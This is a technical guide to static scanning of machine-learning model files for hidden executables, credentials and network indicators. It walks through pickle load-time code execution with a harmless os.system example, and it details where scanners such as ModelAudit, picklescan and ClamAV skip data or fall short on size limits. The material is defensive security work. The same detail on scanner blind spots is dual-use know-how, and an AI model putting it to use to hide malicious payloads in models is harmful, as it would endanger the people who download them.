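# Static scanning of model files for embedded executables, credentials and network calls

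## What a model file contains and what a static scan can see

Static scanning inspects a machine-learning model's files before anyone loads them. A trained model consists of one or more files, which contain mostly numbers. The files can also contain a complete program, a password that a developer left behind, or an instruction that contacts an outside server as soon as somebody opens them. A static scan searches for these three things by reading the files' bytes and structure, without running anything. Teams usually scan when they bring in a third party's model, or just before they release software that includes a model.

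The scan covers every *model artifact*, meaning any file that ships as part of a model. A typical model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, is a folder. Nearly all of its size is *tensor data*, the numerical weights stored in arrays called tensors. A large language model has hundreds of tensors. The folder also holds much smaller files, including a configuration file with settings such as the number of layers. A tokenizer file lists the fragments that a program splits text into before the model processes it, and a chat template arranges a conversation into the single string that the model takes as input. Some folders also hold Python source code for models whose design the standard libraries do not support. The descriptive material, from tensor names and shapes to templates and free text, is called *metadata*.

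Where each part sits depends on the *serialization format*, the rules by which software writes a model to a file and reads it back.

### Three layouts

Most developers build models with the PyTorch library, whose files usually end in .pt or .pth. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the library's save function has written an uncompressed ZIP archive by default since version 1.6.0. The archive starts with an entry called data.pkl, followed by a short note of the byte order, a folder called data/ with files numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a version number. The numbered files hold the raw weights. The data.pkl entry holds everything else about the saved object in *pickle*, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle contains instructions, so a scanner has to interpret a short list of instructions in data.pkl as well as search a very long run of bytes in the numbered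 files. The search is easier without compression because the weights appear in the archive byte for byte.

PyTorch saves whole blocks of memory, so a developer who saves a five-number slice of a 999-number array writes all 999 numbers to disk. A harmless file can therefore hold data that no tensor in the loaded model uses. For tensors on certain kinds of hardware, PyTorch puts the weights into the pickle itself, and the data/ folder may be missing. Archives in TorchScript, an older PyTorch format for models that run outside Python, also have a code/ folder of readable Python-style source files, according to Debian's *serialization.md*, a copy of PyTorch's developer notes.

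The safetensors format is much simpler, on purpose. Hugging Face designed it to replace pickle, and Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* gives the whole layout in a few lines:

- The first 8 bytes are a number, N.
- The next N bytes are a header in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. For every tensor the header gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where its data begin and end.
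- The rest of the file is one buffer of tensor data.

A scanner can check that each tensor's start and end positions match its number type and shape. The documentation's example is a tensor of 16-bit numbers with shape 1 × 16 × 256. It holds 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, so the end position minus the start position must be 8,192. The specification also requires the tensors to fill the entire buffer without gaps, which prevents polyglots (files that are valid in two formats at once). The only official place for free text is an optional map of strings called `__metadata__`. The whole header can be up to 100 MB.

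The library does not check the tensors' values, though, so infinities and NaN values can pass. The rules guarantee that every byte in the buffer belongs to a named tensor, but not that the tensor is a sensible set of weights. Any sequence of bytes, including a program, is a valid array of 8-bit integers.

GGUF is a file format from ggml, a library for running models trained elsewhere. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the file starts with the four letters GGUF, its *magic number*, which is the fixed sequence of bytes that programs use to recognise a file type. A version number follows, then counts of the tensors and metadata entries. The metadata entries come next, each with a key, a type and a value, then a record of each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position. Zero bytes pad the file to a multiple of 32 bytes (unless the metadata set another alignment), and the tensor data fill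 the rest.

GGUF's designers wanted a model to fit in a single file, so the metadata includes material that other formats keep in separate files. It contains the tokenizer's vocabulary, the chat template, a free-form description and sometimes a complete copy of the Hugging Face tokenizer file. At least seven of the standard keys are for web addresses, including links to the model's homepage, code repository and licence, and the same links for its parent models. A harmless GGUF file may therefore contain a dozen URLs.

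### How a pickle calls a function

Of the three layouts, only the PyTorch one contains a pickle, and the pickle makes loading dangerous. A comment in Android's copy of Python's source code describes a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is a small interpreter inside Python. It runs a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, once each and in order, until it reaches one that means stop. It keeps objects on a stack, where new ones go on top. Most opcodes add simple data to the stack, such as a number or a piece of text. A few fetch a Python function by name, and a few call a function already on the stack.

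The documentation of Python's *pickle* module has a harmless example, 35 bytes long: `cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.` (each `\n` is a line break). Loading it prints "hello world" on the screen. The security firm SensePost traced the same pickle opcode by opcode:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `c` | Reads the names `os` and `system`, imports that function, pushes it | os.system |
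| `(` | Pushes a marker | os.system, marker |
| `S` | Pushes the text that follows | os.system, marker, 'echo hello world' |
| `t` | Packs everything above the marker into a list of arguments | os.system, ('echo hello world') |
| `R` | Calls the function with those arguments, pushes the result | 0 |
| `.` | Hands back the result and stops | empty |

The function `os.system` passes its argument to the operating system as a command. Here the command prints two words, but the string could contain a different command. The call happens at the fifth step, while the file is loading and before anyone uses the model for prediction. Instructions that run during loading are called *load-time code*.

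The 35 bytes contain no program in the usual sense. Pickle stores a function by name only, as the Python documentation explains, and the code behind the name is already on the victim's computer. A search for executable files would therefore miss this example. A scanner has to read the opcodes, collect the names and work out which of them the pickle calls. This is easier in one respect than analysing ordinary software, because the pickle machine has no loops or conditions, so every instruction runs in the order listed unless an error stops it. The hard part is knowing what a called function will do. The name can also be missing, because some opcodes refer to functions by number. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study that introduces a new pickle scanner, describes this group of opcodes. Python looks the number up in a registry at load time, so the same bytes can mean different functions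 depending on what was registered beforehand.

A worse problem is that harmless models also import and call functions. Any Python class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and its arguments, and pickle writes both into the file as instructions for rebuilding the object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor class whose instructions call a function that reads weights from disk. Pickle restores complicated objects by importing a function and then calling it, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of an attack, and scanners that flag it raise many false alarms.

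Python has two command-line tools with similar names for inspecting pickle files. `pickle` displays a file's contents by loading it, which executes whatever is inside. `pickletools` lists the file's opcodes without executing them, and the Python documentation recommends it for files from untrusted sources.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch's load function has by default refused to import anything beyond a short list of functions and classes that plain weights require. PyTorch's documentation warns that denial-of-service attacks are still possible and that memory corruption might be too. The bigger problem is that users switch the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed something outside the default list. The maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, disable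 the restriction in their own loading code so that their models keep working. Anyone scanning a pickle therefore cannot rely on a restricted loader to stop what the scan misses.

### How common pickle still is

Qin and colleagues examined the 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. They counted 8,859 of these as pickle because Hugging Face's own pickle scanner had produced a valid result for them. They checked the rest themselves, confirmed 685, ruled out 580 and could not access one. In total, they found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 repositories, which is 9.3% of the repositories sampled. The publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these files has 7.2 million downloads a month.

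Yash Chhabria, an engineer at Promptfoo, which makes security-testing tools for AI, gives a much higher figure in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, an article about the company's scanner. He writes that roughly 45% of popular Hugging Face models still use pickle. The number comes from Kellas and colleagues, who measured 44.9% in March 2025. Both figures can be right, because Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 repositories of any age, including older models that people still download, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, more than a year later. A repository also counted towards the 44.9% if it offered a pickle next to a safetensors copy of the same weights, which publishers often do to support old software. About 21% of models existed only as pickle.

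The two studies also differ in method. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by file extension alone, but this probably explains little of the gap, because when Qin and colleagues checked their suspected pickle files, fewer than 6% turned out to be something else. Most of the gap must come from the age of the repositories and the date of the count, and the published numbers are not enough to separate those two effects. The 9.3% figure is the better guide for a team that deploys only recent releases, while a team with a five-year-old speech or vision model in production should expect something nearer the old figure.

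### Stored bytes and activated code

Qin and colleagues call formats such as pickle code-based, and formats such as safetensors and GGUF data-based. A data-based file has a fixed structure and contains no instructions that could import or call anything. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside security audit of safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, though the auditors found imprecise passages in the specification.

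A model file that is safe to load can still pose a risk when the model is used. Spectra Assure's *How to scan ML models*, the manual of a commercial scanner, classes ONNX, an exchange format for models, as safe, along with safetensors and GGUF. But an ONNX file describes a computation as well as weights, and the computation runs when the model makes a prediction. Kellas and colleagues note that ONNX permits operations that an attacker could abuse in specific settings, though they add that nobody has observed a real attack. Chhabria found a demonstration file in TFLite, a format for phones and small devices that works in a similar way, with operations that write files, read files and run Python. Even a GGUF file holds one thing that software will interpret, the chat template, which is written in a small language with loops and conditions.

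The bytes in a model file do nothing until something activates them. If the description field of a GGUF file contains `os.system` and `echo hello world` from the example above, they remain text however often somebody loads the model. In a pickle, with the right opcodes around them, the same characters form a command. It is therefore useful to ask what would activate each finding, and the answer differs for embedded executables, credentials and network calls.

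An embedded binary is a complete Windows, Linux or macOS program stored somewhere inside a model artifact. If it runs, it can do anything from stealing data to giving an attacker remote control of the machine. Multiplying by weights never starts a program, so unless the artifact is one of the few that are executables by design, other code has to find the bytes, copy them out and launch them. A reviewer who finds a program among the weights should therefore look for that code, which might be in a pickle in the same archive, a Python file in the same folder or an installation script.

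A *secret* is a credential such as a password, an access token or a private key. Secrets don't fit neatly under the rule about bytes at rest, because they can cause harm without anything running on the user's computer. Someone who reads the file can copy the credential and log in from elsewhere until the account's owner cancels it. The victim is that owner, who is often the model's publisher rather than the person who downloaded it, so searching for secrets matters at least as much for models leaving an organisation as for models entering it.

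An outbound connection can carry data away or fetch further instructions from an attacker's server. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. A static scan doesn't run the model, so it can't observe connections, but it can find *network indicators*, which are addresses, imports of networking libraries, and operations that send or receive data. How suspicious an indicator is depends almost entirely on where it appears. The GGUF specification calls for a URL in a file's homepage field, but the same URL passed to a function that a pickle calls at load time is a reason to stop the deployment.

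All of this is *static analysis*, which infers behaviour from the file. *Dynamic analysis* loads the model in an isolated environment and records which files it opens, which processes it starts and which servers it contacts. This gives direct evidence of behaviour, but only for that run, and code that waits for a certain date or machine can remain inactive. It also means running the suspect file. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison for this reason, since it loads the pickle before analysing the trace. A static scan avoids the risk of running the file and can cover parts that a test run never reaches, but it misses whatever is created only during loading. PyTorch includes a small static check that lists every function and class in a file that is not on its default approved list. Its documentation warns that loading can still fail after a user approves every name the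 check lists, because NumPy, Python's standard array library, can build an unlisted data type during loading.

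## Making sure the scanner reads every file

A scanner reports no findings for a file it skips, just as it reports none for a harmless file. Whoever runs the scan therefore needs to know which files the scanner opened and how much of each it read. The first steps are to list the files, identify each one, unpack the archives, send every part to a suitable parser and record anything left unread. ModelAudit, Promptfoo's open-source scanner, is a useful example because its documentation covers most of these steps.

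### Listing the files

A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, so its files can change while its address stays the same. Git records each saved state of the repository as a commit, identified by a code called a commit hash. The team should choose one commit, download everything in it, and compute each file's checksum, a short code that changes if any byte of the file changes. The files that later reach production should have the same checksums.

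Given a model's web address, ModelAudit can also download all the files to a temporary folder, scan them and delete them, according to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*. The address formats on that page name a publisher and a model, but no commit. Anyone who scans this way has to download the model again to deploy it, and the publisher may have changed it in between. Scanning a local copy and deploying that copy is safer. Model registries, the catalogues in which companies keep their models, have the same problem. One sample command in Promptfoo's *Advanced Usage* scans a registry entry called "Latest", which can refer to a different model later.

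Some files only point to other files. DVC, a tool for tracking large files, keeps a small text file in the repository and stores the model elsewhere. ModelAudit follows the pointer and scans the model. A scanner without this feature would read only the text file and find nothing wrong.

ModelAudit can write the inventory as a software bill of materials, a standard list of components, with file types, sizes and checksums. Its `--dry-run` option previews what it would scan. A team should compare the preview with a plain directory listing, because the two may differ. ModelAudit's package page describes a strict mode that scans all file types, which implies that the default mode skips some.

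Files can also be skipped before the scanner starts, and two of Promptfoo's samples need editing before use for this reason. Its sample pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever a developer commits a change to Git, selects files by extension. The list includes .pkl and .safetensors but not .ckpt, .npz or .7z, which ModelAudit can also scan. Its sample GitHub workflow runs when any file in a folder called models/ changes. Elsewhere in the repository, it runs only for changes to files with one of five extensions, which don't include .safetensors or .gguf.

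Python source files usually need a separate scanner, one made for ordinary source code. A model's configuration can include an `auto_map` setting, which specifies the Python code in the repository that Hugging Face's library should use for a custom design. Scanners for serialized models do not inspect this code, according to the developers of a small scanning project called c4nary. They are promoting their own tool, but ModelAudit's documentation partly supports their claim. It lists checks for Python files inside several kinds of model archive, but none for ordinary .py files in a repository. JFrog's *ML Models*, the documentation of a commercial scanner, describes source-code scanning as "not applicable for ML models".

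### Identifying each file by its content

An extension is part of a file's name, and anyone can change it. Even honest extensions can be ambiguous. A .bin file may hold a pickle, a safetensors file, an ONNX model or raw weights. ModelAudit reads the beginning of the file and chooses a scanner by what it finds:

- The marker bytes of a pickle lead to the pickle scanner.
- A JSON header with the right structure leads to the safetensors scanner.
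- An ONNX signature leads to the ONNX scanner.
- The letters PK, the magic number of a ZIP archive, lead to the scanner for PyTorch archives.
- A .bin file with none of these goes to the scanner for raw PyTorch weights.

The second rule has to examine structure because a safetensors file has no magic number and starts with its header's length, which varies. Pickle files can also be hard to identify, since the oldest versions of the format lack the marker used in later ones, a byte with the value 128 followed by a version number. For example, the 35-byte pickle that prints "hello world" starts with the letter c. A scanner that cannot identify a file should therefore try to parse it as a pickle before treating it as a block of numbers.

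The inventory should record each file's extension and detected format. A pickle in a .bin file is normal, but one in a .safetensors file is a finding even if the pickle contains nothing malicious, because users choose safetensors to avoid loading pickles.

A scanner that identifies a file correctly can still miss some of its contents, because the scanner and the loading framework are separate programs. They may differ in where they start reading, which archive entry they open, and which errors they tolerate. A strict scanner may stop at a damaged entry that a lenient loader reads anyway. A ZIP archive also describes its contents twice, in an index at the end and in short headers before the entries, so two programs that rely on different descriptions can read different contents. The loader may then run instructions that the scanner never examined. Better detection rules would not help, because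 the scanner would apply them to the wrong bytes.

The best defence is for the scanner to locate content by the same rules as the production version of the loader. Where a format describes the same thing twice, the scanner should compare the two descriptions and report any conflict. It should also report bytes that belong to no known part of the file, which is easy in safetensors because the format allows no gaps between tensors. A file that causes a parsing error should count as unread, even if the rest of the scan found nothing.

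### Unpacking archives

A PyTorch file is an archive. It may sit inside a TAR archive, which may be a layer of a container image, the package many companies use to ship server software. ModelAudit opens ZIP, TAR and 7-Zip archives and the compressed layers of container images, then passes each file to the scanner for its type. It repeats the process for archives inside archives.

Unpacking an untrusted archive is risky. A zip bomb, for example, is a small archive that expands until it fills the disk or memory. ModelAudit flags ZIP entries that expand to more than 100 times their compressed size, such as a 10 MB entry that expands to over 1 GB. PyTorch archives stay far below this ratio because PyTorch does not compress them, but a harmless compressed array of zeros can exceed it. ModelAudit also looks for entries whose paths would place them outside the destination folder and, in TAR archives,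 for symbolic links, which redirect to another location. It limits the number of entries, their size and the depth of nesting. Promptfoo describes the depth limit as configurable but doesn't give a default, so a team should set it and record the value.

The unpacking code can also have flaws. The release notes of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program from Cisco, list many. In July 2026, the developers fixed a flaw that let malformed ALZ archives abort the scanner or avoid its limits (ClamAV, 2026). In August, they fixed two memory errors in the code that reads ZIP archives. Unpacking should therefore run in an isolated environment without network access or credentials, and with caps on disk space and memory.

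Scanners cannot open some archives. ModelAudit recognises RAR files but cannot unpack them, so it reports them as unsupported and "fail-closed", meaning that it treats an unreadable archive as a problem. Scanners also cannot read an encrypted archive without its password. ModelAudit checks 7-Zip files for encryption. ClamAV can alert on encrypted archives, but its manual shows that this alert is off by default.

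### Which checks run on which format

Once a file reaches a parser, its format determines which checks it gets. The table below summarises Promptfoo's documentation for ten kinds of file. PE, ELF and Mach-O are the executable formats of Windows, Linux and macOS, and a dash means the format's entry lists no such check.

| Format | Executables | Credentials | Network indicators | Other stated checks |
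|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Embedded executables | API keys, tokens, passwords | URLs, IP addresses, sockets | Imports, dangerous functions, opcodes |
| PyTorch ZIP archive | Bundled scripts and binaries | Through the pickle checks | Through the pickle checks | Pickles and Python files inside |
| Raw PyTorch .bin | PE, ELF and Mach-O signatures, shell script headers | – | – | Code patterns, tensor structure |
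| Safetensors | – | – | – | Header, metadata, tensor positions and sizes |
| GGUF | – | – | – | Header, metadata, tensor dimensions and alignment, chat template |
| ONNX | – | – | – | Custom operators, references to outside files, tensor sizes |
| Keras ZIP archive | Executables in the archive | – | – | Layers that contain Python code |
| NumPy | – | – | – | Header, array size, arrays of Python objects |
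| Configuration files | – | Passwords, tokens, secrets | URLs, endpoints, webhooks | Commands, file operations |
| Model cards | – | Credentials, API keys | Suspicious URLs | Links to malicious code |

The entries for safetensors and GGUF cover the header, the metadata and the layout of the tensors, but don't mention searching the tensor data, which make up nearly the whole file. Promptfoo's general descriptions are broader. According to its package page, ModelAudit finds secrets "in model weights or metadata", and Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* lists the detection of PE, ELF and Mach-O files without limiting it to certain formats. The documentation therefore does not establish whether ModelAudit would detect a program inside a safetensors tensor. A team can find out by scanning a test file whose tensor data contain a harmless program, and should repeat the test after each upgrade. Until it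 has a result, it should assume that the scanner has not searched the tensor data.

The PyTorch entry is also ambiguous, because "bundled" binaries could mean only separate files in the archive or also a program inside one of the numbered weight files. The same test is worth running on PyTorch archives.

ModelAudit does read the weights in safetensors files, but it looks for possible signs of a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), not for programs. Its weight-distribution scanner uses a statistical test to find neurons whose values differ strongly from the rest of their layer. The scanner is off by default for large language models, and its list of file types does not include GGUF.

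An installation may also lack a check that the scanner's documentation lists. Some of ModelAudit's scanners need extra Python packages, and one documented error reads "h5py not installed, cannot scan Keras H5 files". ModelAudit runs on Python 3.10 to 3.13, but its developers package the ONNX component only for 3.10 to 3.12, so the same installation command can include that component on one machine and omit it on another. The command `modelaudit doctor --show-failed` lists unavailable scanners and should run at the start of every automated scan, on the machine that does the scanning.

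Users can also switch scanners off. ModelAudit lets them name the scanners to run, and for an archive they must name both the archive scanner and the scanner for the files inside. ModelAudit records the selection in its JSON output, so a reviewer can check which scanners were enabled.

### How four open-source scanners compare

Chhabria compared the formats that four open-source tools supported in March 2026. The comparison comes from Promptfoo, which makes ModelAudit and is now part of OpenAI.

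Hugging Face uses picklescan in its own scanning pipeline. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, can turn a pickle into readable Python. ModelScan comes from Protect AI, which also sells a scanner called Guardian that covers more than 35 formats. These are the most relevant of Chhabria's rows:

| Format | picklescan | Fickling | ModelScan | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
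| Dill (an extended pickle) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch | Yes | .pt and .pth | Yes | Yes |
| Joblib | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| NumPy | Yes | No | .npy only | Yes |
| Keras and TensorFlow SavedModel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ONNX, TFLite | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safetensors, GGUF | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chat templates, configuration files | No | No | No | Yes |
| ZIP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
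| TAR | No | No | No | Yes |
| 7-Zip | Optional | No | No | Yes |

Chhabria counts about 4 format categories for picklescan, 2 for Fickling, 8 for ModelScan and more than 42 for ModelAudit. The ranking is believable, but the totals exaggerate the difference in protection. A "yes" in the table means that a scanner has some checks for a format, and the stated checks for safetensors cover only the header, metadata and tensor layout. One row in the full table, weight-distribution analysis, is not a format. The table may also understate what Fickling can read. Chhabria notes that Fickling ignores file extensions and works on any stream of pickle instructions, so it could probably read a dill file, since dill extends pickle.

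The comparison is little help in choosing a tool for a repository of pickle files, where the quality of each tool's pickle analysis matters far more. It is more useful to a team that receives many formats. If a folder contains a GGUF file and the only scanner is picklescan, that file goes unchecked, even if the scan summary suggests otherwise. Similarly, the generic detection in JFrog's scanner identifies a model and adds it to the inventory but does not check it for malicious content.

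### Size and time limits

Many companies already run antivirus software on every file they receive, but most antivirus tools have a size limit that large models exceed. ClamAV's default limit is 100 MB per file, which an administrator can raise to at most 2 GB. VirusTotal, a service that runs an uploaded file through many antivirus engines, accepts files up to 650 MB. Its *Get a URL for uploading large files* warns that engines can time out on files above 200 MB or not scan them at all, and recommends uploading the contents of a large archive separately. VirusTotal also adds uploads to a dataset that its community can access, which rules the service out for confidential models.

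Storage systems with built-in virus scanning have file size limits too. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size* gives a default limit of 2 GB. The system releases larger files to users unscanned, even if the administrator has made scanning mandatory. Oracle's storage products have a default limit of 1 GB because, according to their documentation, large files such as databases "are unlikely to be executable themselves". That reasoning is sensible for databases but wrong for pickle-based models, which can run code when they are loaded.

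| Tool | Limit | Above the limit | A 40 GB file is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, default setting | 100 MB | Not scanned, no alert by default | 400 times too large |
| ClamAV, highest setting | 2 GB | Not scanned, no alert by default | 20 times too large |
| VirusTotal | 650 MB | No upload possible | About 62 times too large |
| NetApp storage, default | 2 GB | Released unscanned | 20 times too large |
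| Oracle storage, default | 1 GB | Released unscanned by default | 40 times too large |

Publishers often split a large model into several files, but eight 5 GB files would each still exceed every limit in the table. Unpacking helps with some formats. Micah Snyder, a ClamAV developer, announced a separate tool that unpacks ZIP, TAR and other archives too large for ClamAV and scans their contents. Snyder does not mention models, but a 40 GB PyTorch file is a ZIP archive with its weights in numbered files. A weight matrix of 8,192 by 28,672 16-bit numbers takes up 470 MB, which ClamAV can scan once the administrator has raised the default limit. Safetensors and GGUF files are not archives, so unpacking does not help, and they need a scanner that reads a large file piece by piece.

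Even with a higher file size limit, other ClamAV limits can leave a scan incomplete. The 400 MB limit on total data scanned per input counts both an archive and its contents, so a 300 MB PyTorch file counts as about 600 MB and exceeds the limit. Scans also stop after 120 seconds. ClamAV's search for Windows programs embedded in other files has a separate limit of 40 MB. With default settings, a 60 MB model therefore gets an ordinary virus scan but not this search, which is the check most relevant to a program hidden among weights.

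ClamAV's labels make this worse because it marks files above its size limits as "OK", according to a note for its manual in Open Build Service's *clamav document maxsize.patch*. The AlertExceedsMax setting makes ClamAV report these files as "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded" instead. The manual lists file size, total scan size and depth of nesting as the limits that trigger this alert, but not the 40 MB limit.

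A scanner may also skip large files without reporting it. In a mailing-list message, *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV* (2025), Paul Kosinski reported that ClamAV sometimes never scanned large files sent to it over a network, though it could easily scan files of the same size locally. This is one user's observation, but any team can check it with a large test file. Hugging Face also uses ClamAV on the models it hosts, and a member of its forum asked in *ClamAV* how that works for files above 2 GB. A clean ClamAV label beside a 5 GB file is weak evidence that the file is safe unless the site also states that the scan covered the whole file.

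Executables can also be too large to scan. A llamafile combines a model and the program that runs it in one executable. OPSWAT's *Maximum File Size* gives a 2 GB limit for PE, ELF and Mach-O files in the company's analysis sandbox, which excludes any llamafile containing a larger model.

ModelAudit's main constraint is time. It stops after 300 seconds by default, so it would have to process 133 MB per second to read all 40 GB. Promptfoo suggests a two-hour timeout for very large models, which lowers the required speed to less than 6 MB per second. ModelAudit also has an optional size limit, which several of Promptfoo's sample commands set to 1 GB. A team that copies one of those commands will get a warning that its model is too large to scan.

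### Recording what the scanner did not read

Each file in the inventory needs one of three results: the scanner read it completely and found nothing, the scanner found something, or the scanner did not read all of it. Many tools report incompletely read files as clean. ModelAudit reports them separately. Its developers write that recognised scanners report truncated reads (stopping partway through a file) and exhausted budgets (using up the scan's allowance) "instead of presenting them as fully covered results". Timeouts and scans that covered no files also get a different exit code from clean scans.

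A file can have both a finding and an unread part, so the record should include both. It should also say why each part wasn't read, because the remedies differ. A scan that timed out needs to run longer, a missing package needs to be installed, and somebody needs to unpack a RAR file or ask the publisher for another format. The record should also include the scanner's version and the limits in force. Without them, nobody can tell later whether a clean result came from a complete scan.

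Here is what such a record might look like for an invented repository, if the team's test had shown that the scanner does not search safetensors tensor data:

| File | Detected format | Part read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | JSON | All | No findings |
| model-1.safetensors, 5 GB | Safetensors | Header | Incomplete: tensor data not searched |
| optimizer.bin, 9 GB | PyTorch ZIP | First 3 GB | Incomplete: timeout |
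| modeling.py | Python source | None | Not scanned: needs a source-code scanner |
| extras.rar | RAR | None | Not scanned: unsupported archive |

The scan produced no findings, but the scanner read only one of the five files completely. The team can rerun the PyTorch file with a longer timeout, send the Python file to another tool, and search the safetensors file's tensor data separately.

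## Finding embedded Windows, Linux and macOS programs

To find embedded programs, a scanner searches for the bytes that mark the start of an executable, then checks whether the data around each match have an executable's structure. It copies each match that passes into a separate file for malware-analysis tools to examine. Searching for the bytes alone is nearly useless on a large model, because short byte patterns occur by chance among billions of numbers.

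Software that identifies file types usually looks only at a file's first bytes. A program hidden in a model can start anywhere, so the scanner has to try every position, including those inside the tensor data. It needs the signatures below, in which each pair of characters is one byte in hexadecimal.

| Format | First bytes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PE (Windows) | 4D 5A, the letters MZ | 2 bytes |
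| ELF (Linux) | 7F 45 4C 46, a control character and the letters ELF | 4 bytes |
| Mach-O (macOS), 32-bit | FE ED FA CE or CE FA ED FE | 4 bytes |
| Mach-O, 64-bit | FE ED FA CF or CF FA ED FE | 4 bytes |
| Universal Mach-O | CA FE BA BE or CA FE BA BF | 4 bytes |

The ordinary Mach-O signatures come in two byte orders because little-endian processors store a number's least significant byte first and big-endian processors store it last. Current Macs are little-endian, so their 64-bit programs start with CF FA ED FE. A universal file bundles versions of one program for several types of processor, and its header is always big-endian.

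The search misses programs whose bytes are spread over many weights, and compressed or encoded programs unless the scanner unpacks or decodes them first. Base64, a common way to write binary data as text, is easy to handle. A PE file in base64 starts with TV followed by o, p, q or r, so a scanner can look for those characters in a model's metadata and decode what follows.

### How many matches to expect by chance

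Suppose that a file consists of N random bytes. Any one byte has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the first byte of a signature, so a k-byte signature matches at a given position with probability 1/256^k. There are N − k + 1 positions where it could start. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of matches, which for a large file is almost exactly:

expected matches = N / 256^k

For a 40 GB model, N is 40 billion:

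- "MZ" has two bytes, so the scanner should expect 40,000,000,000 / 65,536 ≈ 610,000 matches.
- The ELF signature has four bytes, so it should expect 40,000,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 9.3 matches.

Each of the six Mach-O signatures is also four bytes long, and together they add about 56 matches. These figures are calculated averages, not counts from real files. Most random files of this size would contain between 3 and 15 ELF matches.

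Nobody can review 610,000 matches by hand, and a team that got even nine false reports of a Linux program per file would soon start ignoring the scanner. Checking more bytes reduces these false matches, because each additional byte that must have one particular value makes a chance match 256 times rarer.

### Checking a Windows candidate

The first 64 bytes of a PE file are a header left over from MS-DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. The last four of them, at position 60 (0x3C in hexadecimal), are a pointer. It gives the distance from the letter M to the real Windows header, according to Kaitai Struct's *Microsoft PE (Portable Executable) file format*, a machine-readable description that developers can convert into a parser. Here is the check for an invented 64-bit program:

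1. The scanner reads the pointer, which is 232 in this example.
2. It moves 232 bytes forward from the M and looks for the letters PE followed by two zero bytes.
3. The next two bytes give the processor type. The value 0x8664 stands for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, and 0x14C for 32-bit ones.
4. A later field gives the size of the "optional" header, which every ordinary program has. It starts with 0x20B in a 64-bit program and 0x10B in a 32-bit one.
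5. A table then lists the program's sections, the blocks that contain its code and data, with the position and size of each. These should fit inside the model file.

The second step removes nearly all chance matches. In random data, the pointer leads to an arbitrary place, and the four bytes there have a 1 in 4,294,967,296 chance of being the right ones. The expected number of false candidates in 40 GB falls from 610,000 to about 0.00014, or about one in every 7,000 files of that size. Kaitai Struct's description lists 29 processor types and three values for the start of the optional header. If the scanner also requires one of each, the expected number falls to about 3 in a trillion. This calculation also assumes random bytes.

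The 610,000 pointer lookups add about a minute to the scan if each takes a tenth of a millisecond.

The Windows header can start at different positions in a file. OSDev Wiki, a reference site for operating system developers, warns against skipping the pointer and assuming that the header starts 128 bytes in, as some tools do. Microsoft's linker, which assembles the finished program, usually puts the header 232 bytes in, and developers can change the material in front of it.

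That material is the DOS stub, a tiny program that normally prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode." If these 39 characters follow an MZ match, the match is not plausibly due to chance. A Windows program can lack this text, because Microsoft's linker lets developers replace the stub. Scanner developers should therefore rely on the pointer and treat the text as extra evidence. According to Promptfoo, ModelAudit's scanner for raw PyTorch weights validates the stub when it detects a PE file. The documentation doesn't state whether a program with a different stub would still produce a finding, but a team can test this with a harmless program that has one.

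### Checking Linux and macOS candidates

The three bytes after an ELF file's signature have only a few valid values. The fifth byte of the file gives the class, 1 for 32-bit and 2 for 64-bit. The sixth gives the byte order and is also 1 or 2, and the seventh gives the header version, which must currently be 1. Xinuos' *ELF Header*, the official specification, defines all three. In random data, checking these bytes reduces the expected number of matches from 9.3 to about 0.000002.

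The 16-byte identification block also includes seven bytes of padding, which should be zero. Rejecting a candidate for nonzero padding would be a mistake. Under the specification, programs that read ELF files should ignore these bytes, so a program with unusual padding may still run.

The scanner should next check the file type and the processor type. File type 2 is an executable, and type 3 is a shared object, which can be a library that other programs load. Many current Linux programs also have type 3, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a type 3 file is only a library. Two tables describe the rest of the file. The header gives each table's position, entry size and number of entries, so the scanner can multiply the last two to get the table's size and check that it fits in the file. A program may lack one of the tables, in which case that table's position is zero.

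For an ordinary Mach-O file, the scanner reads the processor type and file type, then a list of load commands, which tell macOS how to place the program in memory. Apple's *loader.h* (2010) defines 11 file types. Requiring one of them reduces the 37 chance matches for the four ordinary signatures to about one match in ten million files. The scanner can also check the size listed in each load command, which must be a multiple of 4 bytes in 32-bit files and 8 bytes in 64-bit files. These sizes must add up to the total in the header, which almost never happens in random data. For example, if a 64-bit program has three commands of 72, 152 and 24 bytes, the total in its header must be 248.

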